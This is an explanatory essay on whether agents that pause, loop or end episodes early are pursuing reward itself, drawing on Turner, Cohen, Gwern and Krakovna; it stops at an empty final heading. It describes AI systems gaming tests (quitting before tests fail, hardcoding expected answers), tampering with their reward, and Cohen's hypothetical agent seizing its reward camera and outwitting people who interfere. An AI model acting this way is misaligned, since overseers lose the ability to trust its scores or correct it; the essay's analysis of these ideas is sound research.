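# Whether Pausing, Looping and Ending an Episode Early Show That an Agent Pursues Reward Itself

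## Episodes, reward and the three behaviours in question

Programs built or trained to score well sometimes get a high score without doing the task. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that paused a game of Tetris just before the next piece would have ended it, and left it paused. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a boat circled a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets, instead of finishing its race. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes programs that learned to die at a precise moment in the Atari game Road Runner, which sent them back to a part of the first level where points came faster than on the second. More recently, some language models working on coding problems have made a program quit before its tests could fail.

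Dying and quitting both cut the task short, so the four cases are examples of three behaviours: pausing, looping and ending early. All three can be called episode manipulation when they raise the score without doing the task. People often cite such cases as evidence that an agent (the program that acts) pursues reward itself, and only until the current round of the task is over. Judging that claim requires some terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical signal.

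### A robot in a corridor

In an invented game, a robot moves along a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5. It starts on square 1, and at each step it moves one square left or right, or waits. Reaching a door on square 5 earns 10 points and ends the game. Stepping onto square 2 earns 1 point, because the designers put a coin there to draw the robot towards the door. The coin reappears every time the robot steps off. To the left of square 1 is a pit, which earns nothing and also ends the game. Otherwise, the game ends after 40 steps.

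An episode is one run, from square 1 to whatever ends it. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, gives plays of a game and trips through a maze as examples, and contrasts them with continuing tasks, which have no natural breaks. The experimenters decide where an episode ends, and this need not be where the game ends. When Saunders and colleagues trained an agent on Space Invaders, they treated each lost life as the end of an episode for learning, even though the game continued.

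Reward is the number the training process assigns to what the agent did. Here it is 1 for the coin, 10 for the door and 0 for everything else. Reward may differ from the score a player sees. Saunders and colleagues divided Road Runner's points by 100 before the learning algorithm used them, and in Space Invaders they clipped every reward to plus or minus one, so a large gain counted no more than a small one.

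The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. A robot that walks straight to the door picks up the coin on the way and gets 11. A robot that steps back and forth between squares 1 and 2 picks up the coin on every odd-numbered step, 20 times in all, for a return of 20. Circling therefore earns more than walking straight to the door, although the designers wanted the robot to go through the door. A robot that could count its steps could do better than either by taking the coin 19 times, setting off for the door on step 38 and reaching it on step 40, for a return of 29.

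Most learning algorithms also discount later rewards, which means that they multiply each one by a factor that shrinks with delay. If γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, the discounted return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ at the second, and so on. With γ at 0.9, the walk to the door is worth 1 + 10 × 0.9³, or about 8.3, and circling is worth about 5.2. With γ at 0.99 the door is worth 10.7 and circling 16.6. A single setting, which the experimenters choose, decides which of the two scores better. Saunders and colleagues used 0.99, at which a point 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one, and a point 500 steps away for less than 1 percent. The distance at which reward stops counting for much is the horizon of the training process.

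Reaching the door or the pit ends the episode under the rules of the game, which is called termination. The fortieth step is a time limit, which experimenters often impose for their own convenience. Among the simulated walking tasks in *Learning to Locomote* (2020), HalfCheetah ends only when the steps run out, while Ant, Hopper, Walker2D and Humanoid can also terminate. The difference matters because many learning algorithms estimate the reward still to come. Suppose time runs out with the robot on square 4, one step from the door. If the algorithm treats this as termination, it counts the future reward as zero. If it treats this as an interruption, it adds its own estimate of the reward that would have followed, in this case close to 10 points. Using the estimate in this way is called bootstrapping.

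Some tasks have no natural time limit, and experimenters impose one only to reset the game and vary the agent's experience. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes treating such a timeout as a true ending, with no further reward to count, as a common mistake. *Learning to Locomote* reports significant improvements, above all on Ant and HalfCheetah, from including an estimate of the reward that would have followed the timeout. It also notes that researchers often don't document which approach they use. Training can therefore take into account reward beyond the end of an episode.

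A policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. The circling robot's policy is to go right on square 1 and left on square 2. In the systems discussed here, the policy is usually a neural network, which produces an action without trying anything out first.

A planner instead runs a copy of the game, tries out sequences of moves, adds up the points and makes the first move of the best sequence. Its horizon is how many steps ahead it looks. In the corridor, a planner with a horizon of two steps (which takes the sooner of two equal gains) circles, because the best it can reach from square 2 is another coin. With a horizon of three, it can reach the door from square 2, so it goes there. With a horizon of five, it circles again, because from square 2 it has time to collect one more coin before the door, and two steps later the same is true. The scoring rule is the same in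 all three cases. Murphy's program is a planner, while the boat and the Road Runner agent are trained policies.

### Training a policy and running it

Reward changes a policy during training. Suppose that the robot, on square 2, is as likely to go left as right. It goes left, circles, and finishes the episode with a return of 20, where its average so far is 12. A simple learning rule raises the preference for going left by

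step size × (return − average return) × (1 − probability of going left)

and lowers the preference for going right by as much. With a step size of 0.1 the change is 0.1 × 8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and once the rule has turned preferences back into probabilities, the robot goes left 69 percent of the time instead of 50. Real algorithms are more elaborate and make a very large number of such adjustments, but the return enters in much the same way, as a quantity that sets the size and direction of a change.

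When training stops, the numbers in the network usually stay fixed. The robot still picks up coins, and the experimenters may still keep a tally, but the tally no longer changes the policy. The robot also has no access to the tally unless the designers include it in the robot's observations. Some systems, however, go on learning while in use.

A planner such as Murphy's program uses the score while acting, because it compares scores every time it chooses its next few button presses. A policy that has finished training can make the same moves without a score. Language models are mostly like the trained policy. During training, a grader, which may be a set of tests, another model or a person, scores what the model wrote, and the training process uses that score to change the model. In ordinary use, the model answers without a score.

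### Four meanings of "pursuing reward"

Someone watching the robot step back and forth over the coin might well say that it is pursuing reward, and could mean any of four things by that.

(a) The behaviour scores highly. Circling returns 20 and finishing returns 11. This is arithmetic, so it would also be true of a robot that moved at random and happened to circle.

(b) The training process selects for high reward. This claim is about how the policy came about. The robot goes left from square 2 because earlier updates strengthened that move when high returns followed it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* mentions the circling boat as a known result of "optimising a proxy", and it uses "optimising" for what a search process does, such as gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to a network's numbers.

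(c) The agent aims at something correlated with reward, which for the robot is the coin. If the designers moved the coin to square 3, the robot would go there, whether or not the coin still gave reward.

(d) The agent aims at the reward signal itself. The coin matters to the robot only as a means to reward. If collecting coins stopped producing reward and waiting began to produce it, the robot would wait as soon as it had reason to expect the change.

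Reward-seeking in the strict sense is (d), in which the agent chooses actions because it expects reward from them, so its choices change when that expectation changes. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, proposed a related criterion, under which a "reward optimizer" is an agent that reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. Such an agent need not represent reward explicitly. Turner accepts (b) but denies that (d) follows from it.

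Ordinary circling fits all four meanings. In the corridor as the designers built it, the coin and the reward always arrive together, so a robot that pursues the coin makes the same moves as one that pursues the reward. A third kind of robot also makes these moves, but its stepping back and forth is a habit that training strengthened and that would persist if the designers removed the coin. For that robot (a) and (b) are true, and it may have nothing that should be called an aim.

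The wording of the original reports makes it easy to confuse these meanings. OpenAI wrote of an agent "prioritizing the acquisition of reward signals", which reads most naturally as (d). However, the boat's higher score on an unfinished course establishes (a), and (b) was true of the boat simply because it was trained by reinforcement learning. Saunders and colleagues wrote that the Road Runner agent learns to kill itself "intentionally". A few lines later they called the same behaviour a local optimum in policy space (a policy that no small change improves), which describes the search carried out in training.

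### Specification gaming

The usual label for all these cases is specification gaming. In *Specification gaming*, a 2020 post from the AI laboratory DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues defined it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They had collected around 60 examples by then. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

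The circling boat was another of their examples, and they traced it to reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for progress as well as for the final result. Shaping speeds up learning, but it can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based". Roughly, and ignoring discounting, this means that the agent loses on the way out whatever reward it gained on the way in. The coin on square 2 has the same flaw as the boat's targets. If the designers gave 1 point for moving from square 1 to square 2 and deducted 1 point for moving back, a round trip would earn nothing, and the walk to the door would still earn 11.

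Krakovna and colleagues blamed such behaviour on the specification, not the learning algorithm. They wrote that it is even a good sign for someone testing algorithms, because the agent has found a novel way to reach the objective it was given. Their definition compares the outcome with the designer's intention. A robot acting from habit, a robot seeking coins and a robot seeking reward can all meet this definition, so classifying a case as specification gaming leaves open the choice between (c) and (d).

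They treat reward tampering as a separate problem, in which an agent interferes with whatever stores or computes its objective, for instance by hijacking the computer it runs on and setting its own reward to a high value. The Tetris program, the boat and the Road Runner agent did not interfere with how their scores were computed. A coding model that stops the tests from running comes closer to tampering.

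### Two inferences

People who cite these cases as evidence that agents pursue reward within the bounds of an episode make two inferences, often without separating them. The first is that because the agent paused, looped or quit, it was pursuing reward, which is aim (d). The second is that because it was pursuing reward, it was pursuing only the current episode's reward. If both conclusions are true of an agent, it is an episode-bound reward-seeker, one that gives weight only to reward in the episode it is in.

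The second inference does not follow just because the return sums reward over one episode. The return describes what training counted, which may differ from what the trained agent cares about. With bootstrapping, training can even count estimated reward from after the time limit.

Adding a lever to the corridor separates the two possibilities. The lever is on square 1, gives no reward itself, takes ten steps to pull and doubles the value of every coin in the next episode. A circling robot that pulls it misses 5 coins, which reduces its return in this episode to 15, but it can collect 40 points in the next. Its total over the two episodes is then 55, compared with 40 for circling alone. A robot that seeks reward in any episode will pull the lever if it has learned what the lever does, while one whose reward-seeking is episode-bound will leave it alone. Without the lever, both robots step back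 and forth over the coin in the same way.

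## The view that these behaviours show agents pursuing reward

These behaviours make little sense as attempts at the task. OpenAI reported that its boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. A player who was merely bad at racing would also do these things but would lose points as a result, whereas the boat scored about 20 percent higher on average than human players. The Road Runner agent's deaths kept it from reaching the second level. Murphy's program gave up any chance of placing another piece, and a coding model that quits before the tests can fail leaves the program broken.

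The main reason for saying that these agents pursue reward is that they all did badly at the task but scored well. The score explains behaviour that otherwise looks incompetent, and it explains why agents playing quite different games departed from the task in whatever way improved their score. Supporters can add that knowing the reward lets an observer predict such behaviour in advance, sometimes with very simple arithmetic.

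### Adding a constant to every step

Suppose a game gives 1 point per step and nothing else, and the player can end it at any time. An episode of n steps returns n, so the best policy is to keep the episode going as long as possible by waiting, circling or pausing. If the game instead takes away 1 point per step, an episode of n steps returns −n, and the best policy is to end it at once.

Even a much smaller constant can matter. For example, a game might have two routes to the end, one that takes 5 steps and earns 3 points in total and another that takes 50 steps and earns 2.

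| Change to each step | 5-step route | 50-step route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 5 steps |
| Add 0.1 | 3.5 | 7 | 50 steps |
| Subtract 0.1 | 2.5 | −3 | 5 steps |

If the designers add c to the reward at every step, a route of n steps with a total reward of R returns R + cn. A 5-step route with a reward of 3 and a 50-step route with a reward of 2 then have equal returns when 3 + 5c = 2 + 50c, which makes c about 0.022. Any larger bonus makes the long route better. This effect requires the agent to have some control over how long the episode lasts. If every episode ran for exactly 40 steps, the constant would add 40c to every return without changing the ranking of policies.

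In the corridor, a charge for each step can produce looping, finishing or dying. If the designers deduct c points per step, the robot's main options are as follows:

- Walking to the door takes 4 steps and returns 11 − 4c.
- Taking the coin 19 times and reaching the door on step 40 returns 29 − 40c.
- Stepping straight into the pit takes one step and returns −c.

With a charge per step below 0.5, the best policy is to circle and leave at the last moment. Between 0.5 and about 3.7, it is to walk to the door, as the designers wanted. Above that, it is to step into the pit, because the three extra steps to the door lose more than the 11 points they gain. Theorists have described ideal agents that would choose death under such a rule, and some trained agents do change their behaviour when the sign of the reward changes.

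The best evidence for this view is that a robot circles under one constant penalty and jumps into the pit under another. The penalty has nothing to do with coins, doors or pits, so neither a liking for coins nor a wish to reach the door would explain the change. An agent whose behaviour changes with this penalty seems to pursue only reward.

### From predicting the behaviour to naming the aim

The arithmetic shows which policy is best under each rule. It predicts a trained agent's behaviour only if training produced that policy or one close to it. Inferring what the agent aims at requires a further premise.

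However, the flip usually occurs between agents. The designers train one robot with a charge of 0.1 and another, from scratch, with a charge of 4. The first circles and the second steps into the pit. Reward explains the difference because it determined which moves training strengthened in each robot, but this is meaning (b), selection by the training process. Neither robot ever faced a change in the charge, so each may have only a habit that suits the charge it was trained with.

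The flip would be much better evidence for (d), an aim at reward itself, if it happened within a single robot. For example, a robot trained with a charge of 0.1 might learn that the charge had risen to 4 and go to the pit without further training. A habit of circling would not produce that change. A planner passes this test easily, because once the designers edit its scoring rule, its next search uses the new one.

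Even if we can predict an agent's behaviour by assuming it pursues reward, that also doesn't rule out that it pursues something that accompanies reward. Turner pointed out in *Reward is not the optimization target* that if an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

OpenAI's account of the boat endorses the view less firmly than its phrase "prioritizing the acquisition of reward signals" suggests. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who wrote the post, presented the boat as a case of designers specifying the wrong reward because they had assumed that the game's score would reflect progress in the race. They proposed having the agent imitate human players, adding human feedback, and inferring a common-sense reward function from many similar games. Each of these remedies could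 work whether the boat was pursuing reward, pursuing targets or acting from habit.

### Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Bengio

In an essay on his website, TurnTrout, Turner recalled that in 2022 prominent thinkers seemed to assume that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers by definition. His main example was Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *AGI Ruin* lists reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal.

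Yudkowsky's text does not fit the charge well. In one passage that Turner disputes, Yudkowsky argues that reward is an unreliable sign that an AI did what people wanted, because the AI could also get a high reward by deceiving or replacing the people who give it. He writes that a powerful AI that strongly optimised the reward signal would kill everyone, "even if it ends up perfectly inner-aligned on that reward signal". This describes what would happen if an AI pursued reward. Two items earlier, Yudkowsky denies that training makes an AI do so. He writes that training hard on an exact loss function (a number that training pushes down, as it pushes reward up) does not make the AI represent that function and keep pursuing it in new environments. He cites humans, whom evolution selected for leaving descendants but who mostly don't pursue that goal.

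In another passage, closer to what Turner had in mind, Yudkowsky writes that, on paper, current methods can align an AI only with direct functions of its sense data and reward. Turner objected in a separate TurnTrout post that nobody knows how to make an AI care about its reward either. But even in that passage, Yudkowsky was discussing what the methods could achieve if they worked as designed.

Nick Bostrom states the view more plainly in his book *Superintelligence*, in a passage Turner quotes in the same post. Bostrom wrote that reinforcement learning methods typically create a system that seeks to maximise a reward signal, and that such a system tends towards wireheading (taking control of its own reward) as it becomes more intelligent. Turner also attributes the view to Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, based on a talk at an AI alignment workshop. According to Turner, Bengio was speaking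 about what trained policies do outside their training conditions, and later seemed to retreat from the claim. This is a second-hand account from someone who disagreed with the talk, so it is weak evidence of what Bengio thinks. However, Bengio did cite a paper that argues for the conclusion instead of assuming it.

### Why an advanced agent might intervene in its own reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. Michael Cohen explained the argument with a thought experiment in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that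 number as its reward.

The agent now has to work out where reward comes from. One hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box, and another is that it equals whatever number the camera picks up. Everything the agent has seen so far fits both. The difference matters to an agent that plans ahead, because if the camera hypothesis is true, there may be an easy way to get the maximum reward. So the agent has reason to run a test, such as holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box reads 0.6. The box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6, and the camera hypothesis predicts 1. The agent receives 1, so from then on its best plan is to control what the camera sees and stop anyone from interfering.

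The box in this story is perfect, so specifying the goal better would not help. Cohen and colleagues hold that no observation could refute the hypothesis that sending the reward was what satisfied the designers. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, had already written that reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to gain power so that it can intervene in the provision of its own reward.

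The conclusion depends on six assumptions, which Cohen defended in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. Four of them lead to the conclusion that the agent would run the experiment with the camera. The agent must be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its environment, and must rationally weigh what it would gain and lose by learning. It must have no strong built-in bias against the camera hypothesis, and must lose little by running the test. The other two are that an agent with enough options could probably gain the power it needs, and that it would probably outwit the people trying to stop it.

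Cohen argues that an agent can't accrue reward extremely well across many environments without trying to. His example is an agent that keeps being dropped into unfamiliar video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it has to use its first attempts at a game to find out what brings reward, and then do that. Having found that this strategy works in new games, he adds, the agent would at least consider it elsewhere. Cohen concedes that in narrow settings an agent might never try to work out where reward comes from, because it isn't trying to get reward. For example, an agent that only wants to win at chess could collect reward at a superhuman rate if reward came only from winning.

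Critics replied that people manage new games by starting with an idea of what success looks like and adjusting it. Cohen answered that if reward is the measure of success, looking for the source of success is the same as looking for the source of reward. This is persuasive for the video games, but an agent that treats the score as evidence about a game's aim may not value the score itself. A student, for example, can use exam marks to find out what a teacher wants without caring about the marks.

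Part of the disagreement is about words. Cohen told Hear This Idea that saying an agent believes reward comes from winning at chess means the same as saying it just wants to win at chess. He counts the agent as maximising reward under either description. Under the definitions used for the corridor, an agent whose belief is unshakeable has aim (c), something correlated with reward, and only an agent that would abandon chess for a better source of reward has aim (d).

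Cohen expects an agent that has only seen chessboards to be heavily biased towards the simple hypothesis that reward comes from winning, in which case his third assumption fails. It may fail for the boat too, because a policy trained to play a racing game in a small simulated world looks much more like the chess agent than like the agent with the camera. Cohen is also wary of using the boat as an illustration. He told the interviewers that it could leave people thinking a more careful choice of reward would solve the problem, when his argument applies even to a perfect measure.

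Cohen also answers Yudkowsky's point about evolution. He says that evolution is slow and tests its products only in situations that occur, and that sperm banks are too recent for it to have produced people keen to use them. A reinforcement learning algorithm with a good model of the world, he argues, could train a policy on imagined situations, including sperm banks, and so remove many of the gaps between what the policy pursues and what brings reward. This is a forecast about better algorithms, not evidence that the boat or the Road Runner agent had closed those gaps.

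### Learning across many tasks

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on machine learning, argues that even a training algorithm that only strengthens successful actions can produce a network that pursues reward, because the network may itself learn how to learn.

In his example, one button gives 1 point and another gives nothing. A simple network that receives no input, trained while the left button gives the point, learns to press left. If the experimenters stop training and swap the rewards, it keeps pressing left. They then train a recurrent network, which carries information from one choice to the next, with its past rewards as input, and they swap the buttons' rewards from time to time. After a swap, this network presses the wrong button a few times, say five, and then switches, even though training has stopped and its weights are fixed. It has learned that swaps happen, that they are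 rare, and how many failures in a row make one likely.

Here one running agent changes its behaviour in response to reward, whereas the flips were between separately trained robots. In the two-button world, this meets the criterion for reward-seeking. However, as Gwern notes, a one-line rule could replace the network by repeating the last choice while rewards have been good and switching when they have not. That rule would be useless if reward began to come from pressing neither button. The example therefore shows that training can make an agent sensitive to reward over the range of changes that training covered. Training across many more kinds of task might produce something more general, as Cohen's video games also suggest.

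Gwern goes further and claims that humans and language models do in fact optimise reward, and that this is why models such as Anthropic's Claude find unintended ways to score well. Cohen disagrees about humans. He thinks most people do not pursue hits of dopamine, the brain chemical often likened to a reward signal, and that this is because many human goals are innate and did not come from reinforcement.

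The argument is stronger for language models. They train on a wide variety of tasks with different graders, which could reward learning what each grader rewards. They normally receive no reward in use, but Gwern's example can be extended to cover this. If an input showed which button gave reward, the network would learn to rely on that input and could switch buttons without failing first. A language model can similarly read the tests that its code has to pass. Reward-seeking in language models is therefore possible, but Gwern's causal claim needs more support, because a model that had simply learned to satisfy whatever tests it can see would exploit them too. Gwern himself says, more carefully, that the outcome depends on the system, its environment and the amount of training.

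### Whether successful prediction is enough

Supporters of the view might reply that critics ask for too much. People who have never examined a chess program's code still say it is trying to win, because that description predicts its moves. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of describing a system the intentional stance and defended it because it predicts well. Even Turner's criterion for a reward optimizer concerns only what an agent reliably chooses. If describing the boat as pursuing reward predicts what it does, then on this account the boat pursues reward, and there is no further fact about its motives to discover.

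Successful prediction can justify attributing goals to an agent, but it supports one goal over another only where the two lead to different predictions. "It goes after the targets" and "it repeats a turn that training strengthened" predict the boat's circles in the lagoon as well as "it pursues reward" does. Supporters could answer that reward explains every case, whereas the alternatives need targets for the boat and something else for Road Runner. But these were separate agents, each trained on its own reward, and that training explains why each one's behaviour fits its reward. The shared explanation would count for more if one agent met many different graders and followed each of them, including some that rewarded things its training never had.

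The view still needs evidence about the running agent. For a trained policy, that evidence would be a switch like the one Gwern describes, made without further training. OpenAI reported no such trial with the boat, for example a race in which the targets stopped giving reward and the finishing line started to. A fair trial would also have to let the agent find out about the change. As Cohen observed of similar experiments, an agent that no longer sees its reward cannot correct a mistaken idea of where reward comes from, so its failure to switch would not show indifference to reward.

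## The view that reward shapes a policy without becoming its target

A trained agent's behaviour can fit its reward closely even if the agent doesn't pursue reward. Alex Turner argued this in *Reward is not the optimization target*, starting from how reward affects a network during training. In a note added in September 2023, Turner limited the argument to policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly so that actions followed by high returns become more likely.

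### How reward enters the update

The learning rule for the corridor robot was a simple policy-gradient rule. The general form is

θ ← θ + α × (G − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

θ (theta) stands for the network's adjustable numbers, α (alpha) for the learning rate, and G for the return. The baseline b is usually an estimate of the average return. π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and the gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely. An episode contributes one such term for each step.

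Reward enters only through G − b, which multiplies the gradient, so a return below the baseline makes the action less likely.

Suppose a policy makes a single choice between "loop" and "race". Looping returns 10 and racing returns 8. The policy stores one number for each action, called a logit, and a formula called softmax turns the two logits into probabilities:

P(loop) = exp(loop logit) ÷ (exp(loop logit) + exp(race logit))

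The logits start equal, so the policy is as likely to loop as to race. The baseline is 9 and the learning rate is 0.5. With softmax, the gradient for the chosen action's logit is 1 minus that action's probability, which is 0.5 here. The gradient for the other action's logit is the negative of that action's probability, which is −0.5 here.

- If the policy loops, G − b is 1. The loop logit rises by 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the race logit falls by 0.25.
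- If the policy races, G − b is −1. The race logit falls by 0.25 and the loop logit rises by 0.25.

Either way, the gap between the logits grows by 0.5, and the chance of looping becomes 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.5)), or about 0.62. After a second update it is about 0.71 if the policy looped that time and about 0.75 if it raced.

The baseline makes learning steadier. With a baseline of 0, the first update would have raised the chance of looping to 99 percent if the policy looped and cut it to 2 percent if it raced, because a return of 8 would have counted as a success. The gap between the two logits would still have grown by 0.5 on average. The policy takes one action, and the training program then changes its logits by an amount that depends on the return, so the policy never compares 10 with 8.

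Suppose the experimenters stop training after the first update and set the reward for both actions to zero. The policy still loops 62 percent of the time, because the formula that produces its actions contains the logits but not the reward. Further training would not necessarily reduce the looping either. If every return and the baseline are zero, G − b is zero, and so is each update.

The finished policy also contains no record of how large the rewards were. If looping had returned 110 and racing 108, with a baseline of 109, every update would have been the same.

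### From the update rule to the agent's aims

A real network computes its preferences from many internal signals, and an update changes the weights on the signals that were active. For example, a policy's preference for looping might be a weighted sum of two signals, with both weights starting at zero. The first signal is 1 when a target is in view, and the second is 1 when the network predicts reward. If the policy loops while only the first signal is active, the same learning rate and returns raise the first weight by 0.25 and leave the second at zero. If both signals are active, both weights rise by 0.25.

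Turner illustrates this with a person who eats pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". A person who had been thinking only about friends and pizza would mostly become more inclined to seek those out, whereas one who had been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding" would become more inclined to act for the sake of reward. Turner concludes that the most direct way to become a reward optimiser is to be motivated by reward already.

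Turner suggests replacing the word "reward", which sounds pleasant, with "cognition-updater". In his example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can, and the robot later learns that the button causes updates. Turner doubts that the robot would then want to press the button itself, because training has strengthened its ways of dealing with trash and knowing what the button does gives it no new motive. He adds that a robot that cares about trash has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to care about pressing buttons instead. This second argument applies only to an agent that can foresee how training will change it, so it is of little help with a boat in a racing game.

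The essay originally described reward as strengthening whatever computations came before it. This is not true of policy-gradient methods in general, so in November 2022 Turner corrected it to say that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. In the two-action example, for instance, when the policy races and gets a below-average return, the update strengthens looping, even though the policy had not just looped.

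Turner's second claim is that a reward function is not the agent's utility function. A utility function scores each outcome by how good the agent considers it, whereas a reward function, in his view, supplies a schedule of updates. Reward shaping shows the difference clearly, since the point the designers gave for the corridor's coin did not reflect a preference for coins. Whether the robot comes to prefer coins depends on how the updates change its network, which the reward function alone does not determine.

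Mathematicians have proved that some reinforcement learning algorithms converge on the policy with the highest return, but the proofs don't refute Turner because they depend on conditions that real training does not meet, such as trying out every action. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps a table with an estimated value for each state and repeatedly passes those values back to neighbouring states. A large reward far away eventually raises the value of every state from which the agent can reach it. Turner remarks that such an algorithm could force someone to cross the world for cocaine. In real training, a hidden panel worth a million points in the boat's lagoon would have had no effect on the policy unless the boat had hit it.

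The claim concerns what an agent mainly cares about, and Turner expects generally intelligent agents trained this way to also have weaker, secondary values around reward. He also thinks most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. This is in tension with his use of people as examples of agents that care about things other than reward, although he notes that pleasure and the brain's reward signal may not be the same.

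### Selection and incentives

*Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022), a post on the online forum LessWrong, restates Turner's point in terms of selection. People often compare reinforcement learning to teaching a dog to sit by giving it a biscuit each time it does. The post instead compares it to telling 100 dogs to sit, breeding from those that do and killing the rest. Eventually this produces dogs that sit on command, though no dog has ever received a biscuit. Similarly, a model acts through a series of episodes, and then a separate process scores them and alters the model's parameters.

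The post's main evidence is an experiment by Langosco and colleagues with the game CoinRun. They rewarded an agent for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent still ran to the right. Training had selected equally for "go to the coin" and "go right", because the two had always led to the same place. In this case, training on reward did not make the agent follow the thing that earned it. The experiment is less decisive about whether the agent pursued reward itself, since a reward-seeker that still expected reward at the right-hand end would also have gone there.

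A model can have information about reward, so the argument in *Models Don't "Get Reward"* does not always hold. The argument is that any goal a model learns will obviously be something other than getting more reward, because the model never sees the reward. As a reader pointed out in a comment, however, designers can give the reward value to the model, and Gwern's two-button network received its past rewards as input. A language model can also read about reward in its training text.

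Another weakness of the comparison with dogs is that a breeder chooses among many animals, while gradient descent makes repeated small changes to one network. A commenter on *Models Don't Get Reward* cautioned against thinking of gradient descent only as a way to select a high-scoring model. Turner's argument depends on what happens during training, because if a network makes no predictions about reward early on, the first updates have no such predictions to strengthen.

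The post describes a model that pursues an internal goal highly correlated with human approval, which is aim (c), something correlated with reward. It notes that training would favour such a model. The post does not claim that models trained on reward will be harmless or aimless, and the model it describes might deceive people to reach its goal.

### Turner's later essay on reward hacking

By 2025, language models were often getting high scores by unintended means, such as writing a test's expected answers into their code. People usually call this reward hacking, and some asked Turner whether it proved him wrong. He replied in *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025).

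Turner argues that the term covers two different things, reward optimisation and specification gaming. In reward optimisation, an AI tries to increase the reward number for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the function that computes it or by searching for an input that maximises its reward model's score. He classes nearly all observed cases as specification gaming and says that his 2022 essay was only about reward optimisation.

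*Confusion around the term reward hacking* identifies a common usage in which the term describes a relation between a model, the reward function that trained it and the reward function that would have captured what the designers wanted. On this usage, no one can diagnose reward hacking by looking at the model alone. Calling the boat a reward hacker compares its behaviour with the two reward functions but does not establish what the boat is aiming for.

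For evidence about reward optimisation itself, Turner cites Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which researchers tried to lead Claude step by step towards modifying its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, although the reward function was clearly broken. He takes this as support for his 2022 prediction that trained systems would not mainly try to optimise the reward signal.

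The low count is stronger evidence because the researchers were trying to encourage tampering. But tampering is only one way to pursue reward. An agent might choose every action for its expected reward yet never tamper, either because it hadn't thought of it or because it expected to fail. Turner acknowledges that there are no experimental data on reward optimisation without tampering, and that different motives can produce identical behaviour.

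Turner does not think a model's written reasoning settles the matter either. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating a way of talking about AI from its training text. It may also want reward as a means to something else. The sentence counts against Turner's view only if the model wants reward for its own sake.

In the comments on the 2025 essay, a reader questioned whether the two classes are distinct, giving the example of an AI that had to make a function run quickly and overwrote the timer to show zero. Another commenter suggested looking at where the AI intervenes in the causal chain from its action to the reward number. Under this approach, overwriting the timer is specification gaming, because the timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera.

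However, Cohen's imagined agent also interferes with an input when it holds a piece of paper in front of its camera, and it does so because it wants reward. Where an agent intervenes therefore does not show what it is aiming for.

Another commenter placed o3, a language model from OpenAI, somewhere in between. In the commenter's view, o3 optimises for reward in a very weak sense, because its aim seems to be to "solve the task", and its version of the task is closer to what earns reward than to what people intend. The commenter doubted that o3 would short-circuit its own reward if it could. By the definitions used for the corridor, o3 would then be a case of (c) with an aim unusually close to reward.

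### What Turner conceded

In 2022, Turner argued that reward-seeking could become a system's main goal only if it took hold early in reinforcement learning, when the system would not yet know about reward. He no longer endorses this argument. It fits an agent that starts from random parameters, but a language model already has the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, because it has learned to predict large amounts of text during pretraining. In the example with two signals, the signal for predicted reward could be active from the first episode, and training could strengthen it along with everything else.

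The 2022 essay mentioned that pretraining would change a network's starting point in ways its author had not analysed. This is one reason he now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did then. Another is that a model may have learned from its training text that smart AIs always try to get reward, and may behave accordingly once it identifies itself as one. He also thinks it would be easy to make a language model put reward first, perhaps just by telling it to. But he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning alone will not produce an agent that meets his criterion for a reward optimiser.

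The experiment in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* offers some support to each side. The researchers interpret the model as having learned many hacking strategies suited to particular contexts, with "some light drive" to use them over honest attempts. This is what one would expect if training strengthens particular actions in particular situations. But the model could sometimes find new hacks in unfamiliar environments, which learned habits do not easily explain. Outside those contexts, its training seemed to generalise very little, except that the model would seek success or reward when either was fairly easy to get.

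### Objections and replies

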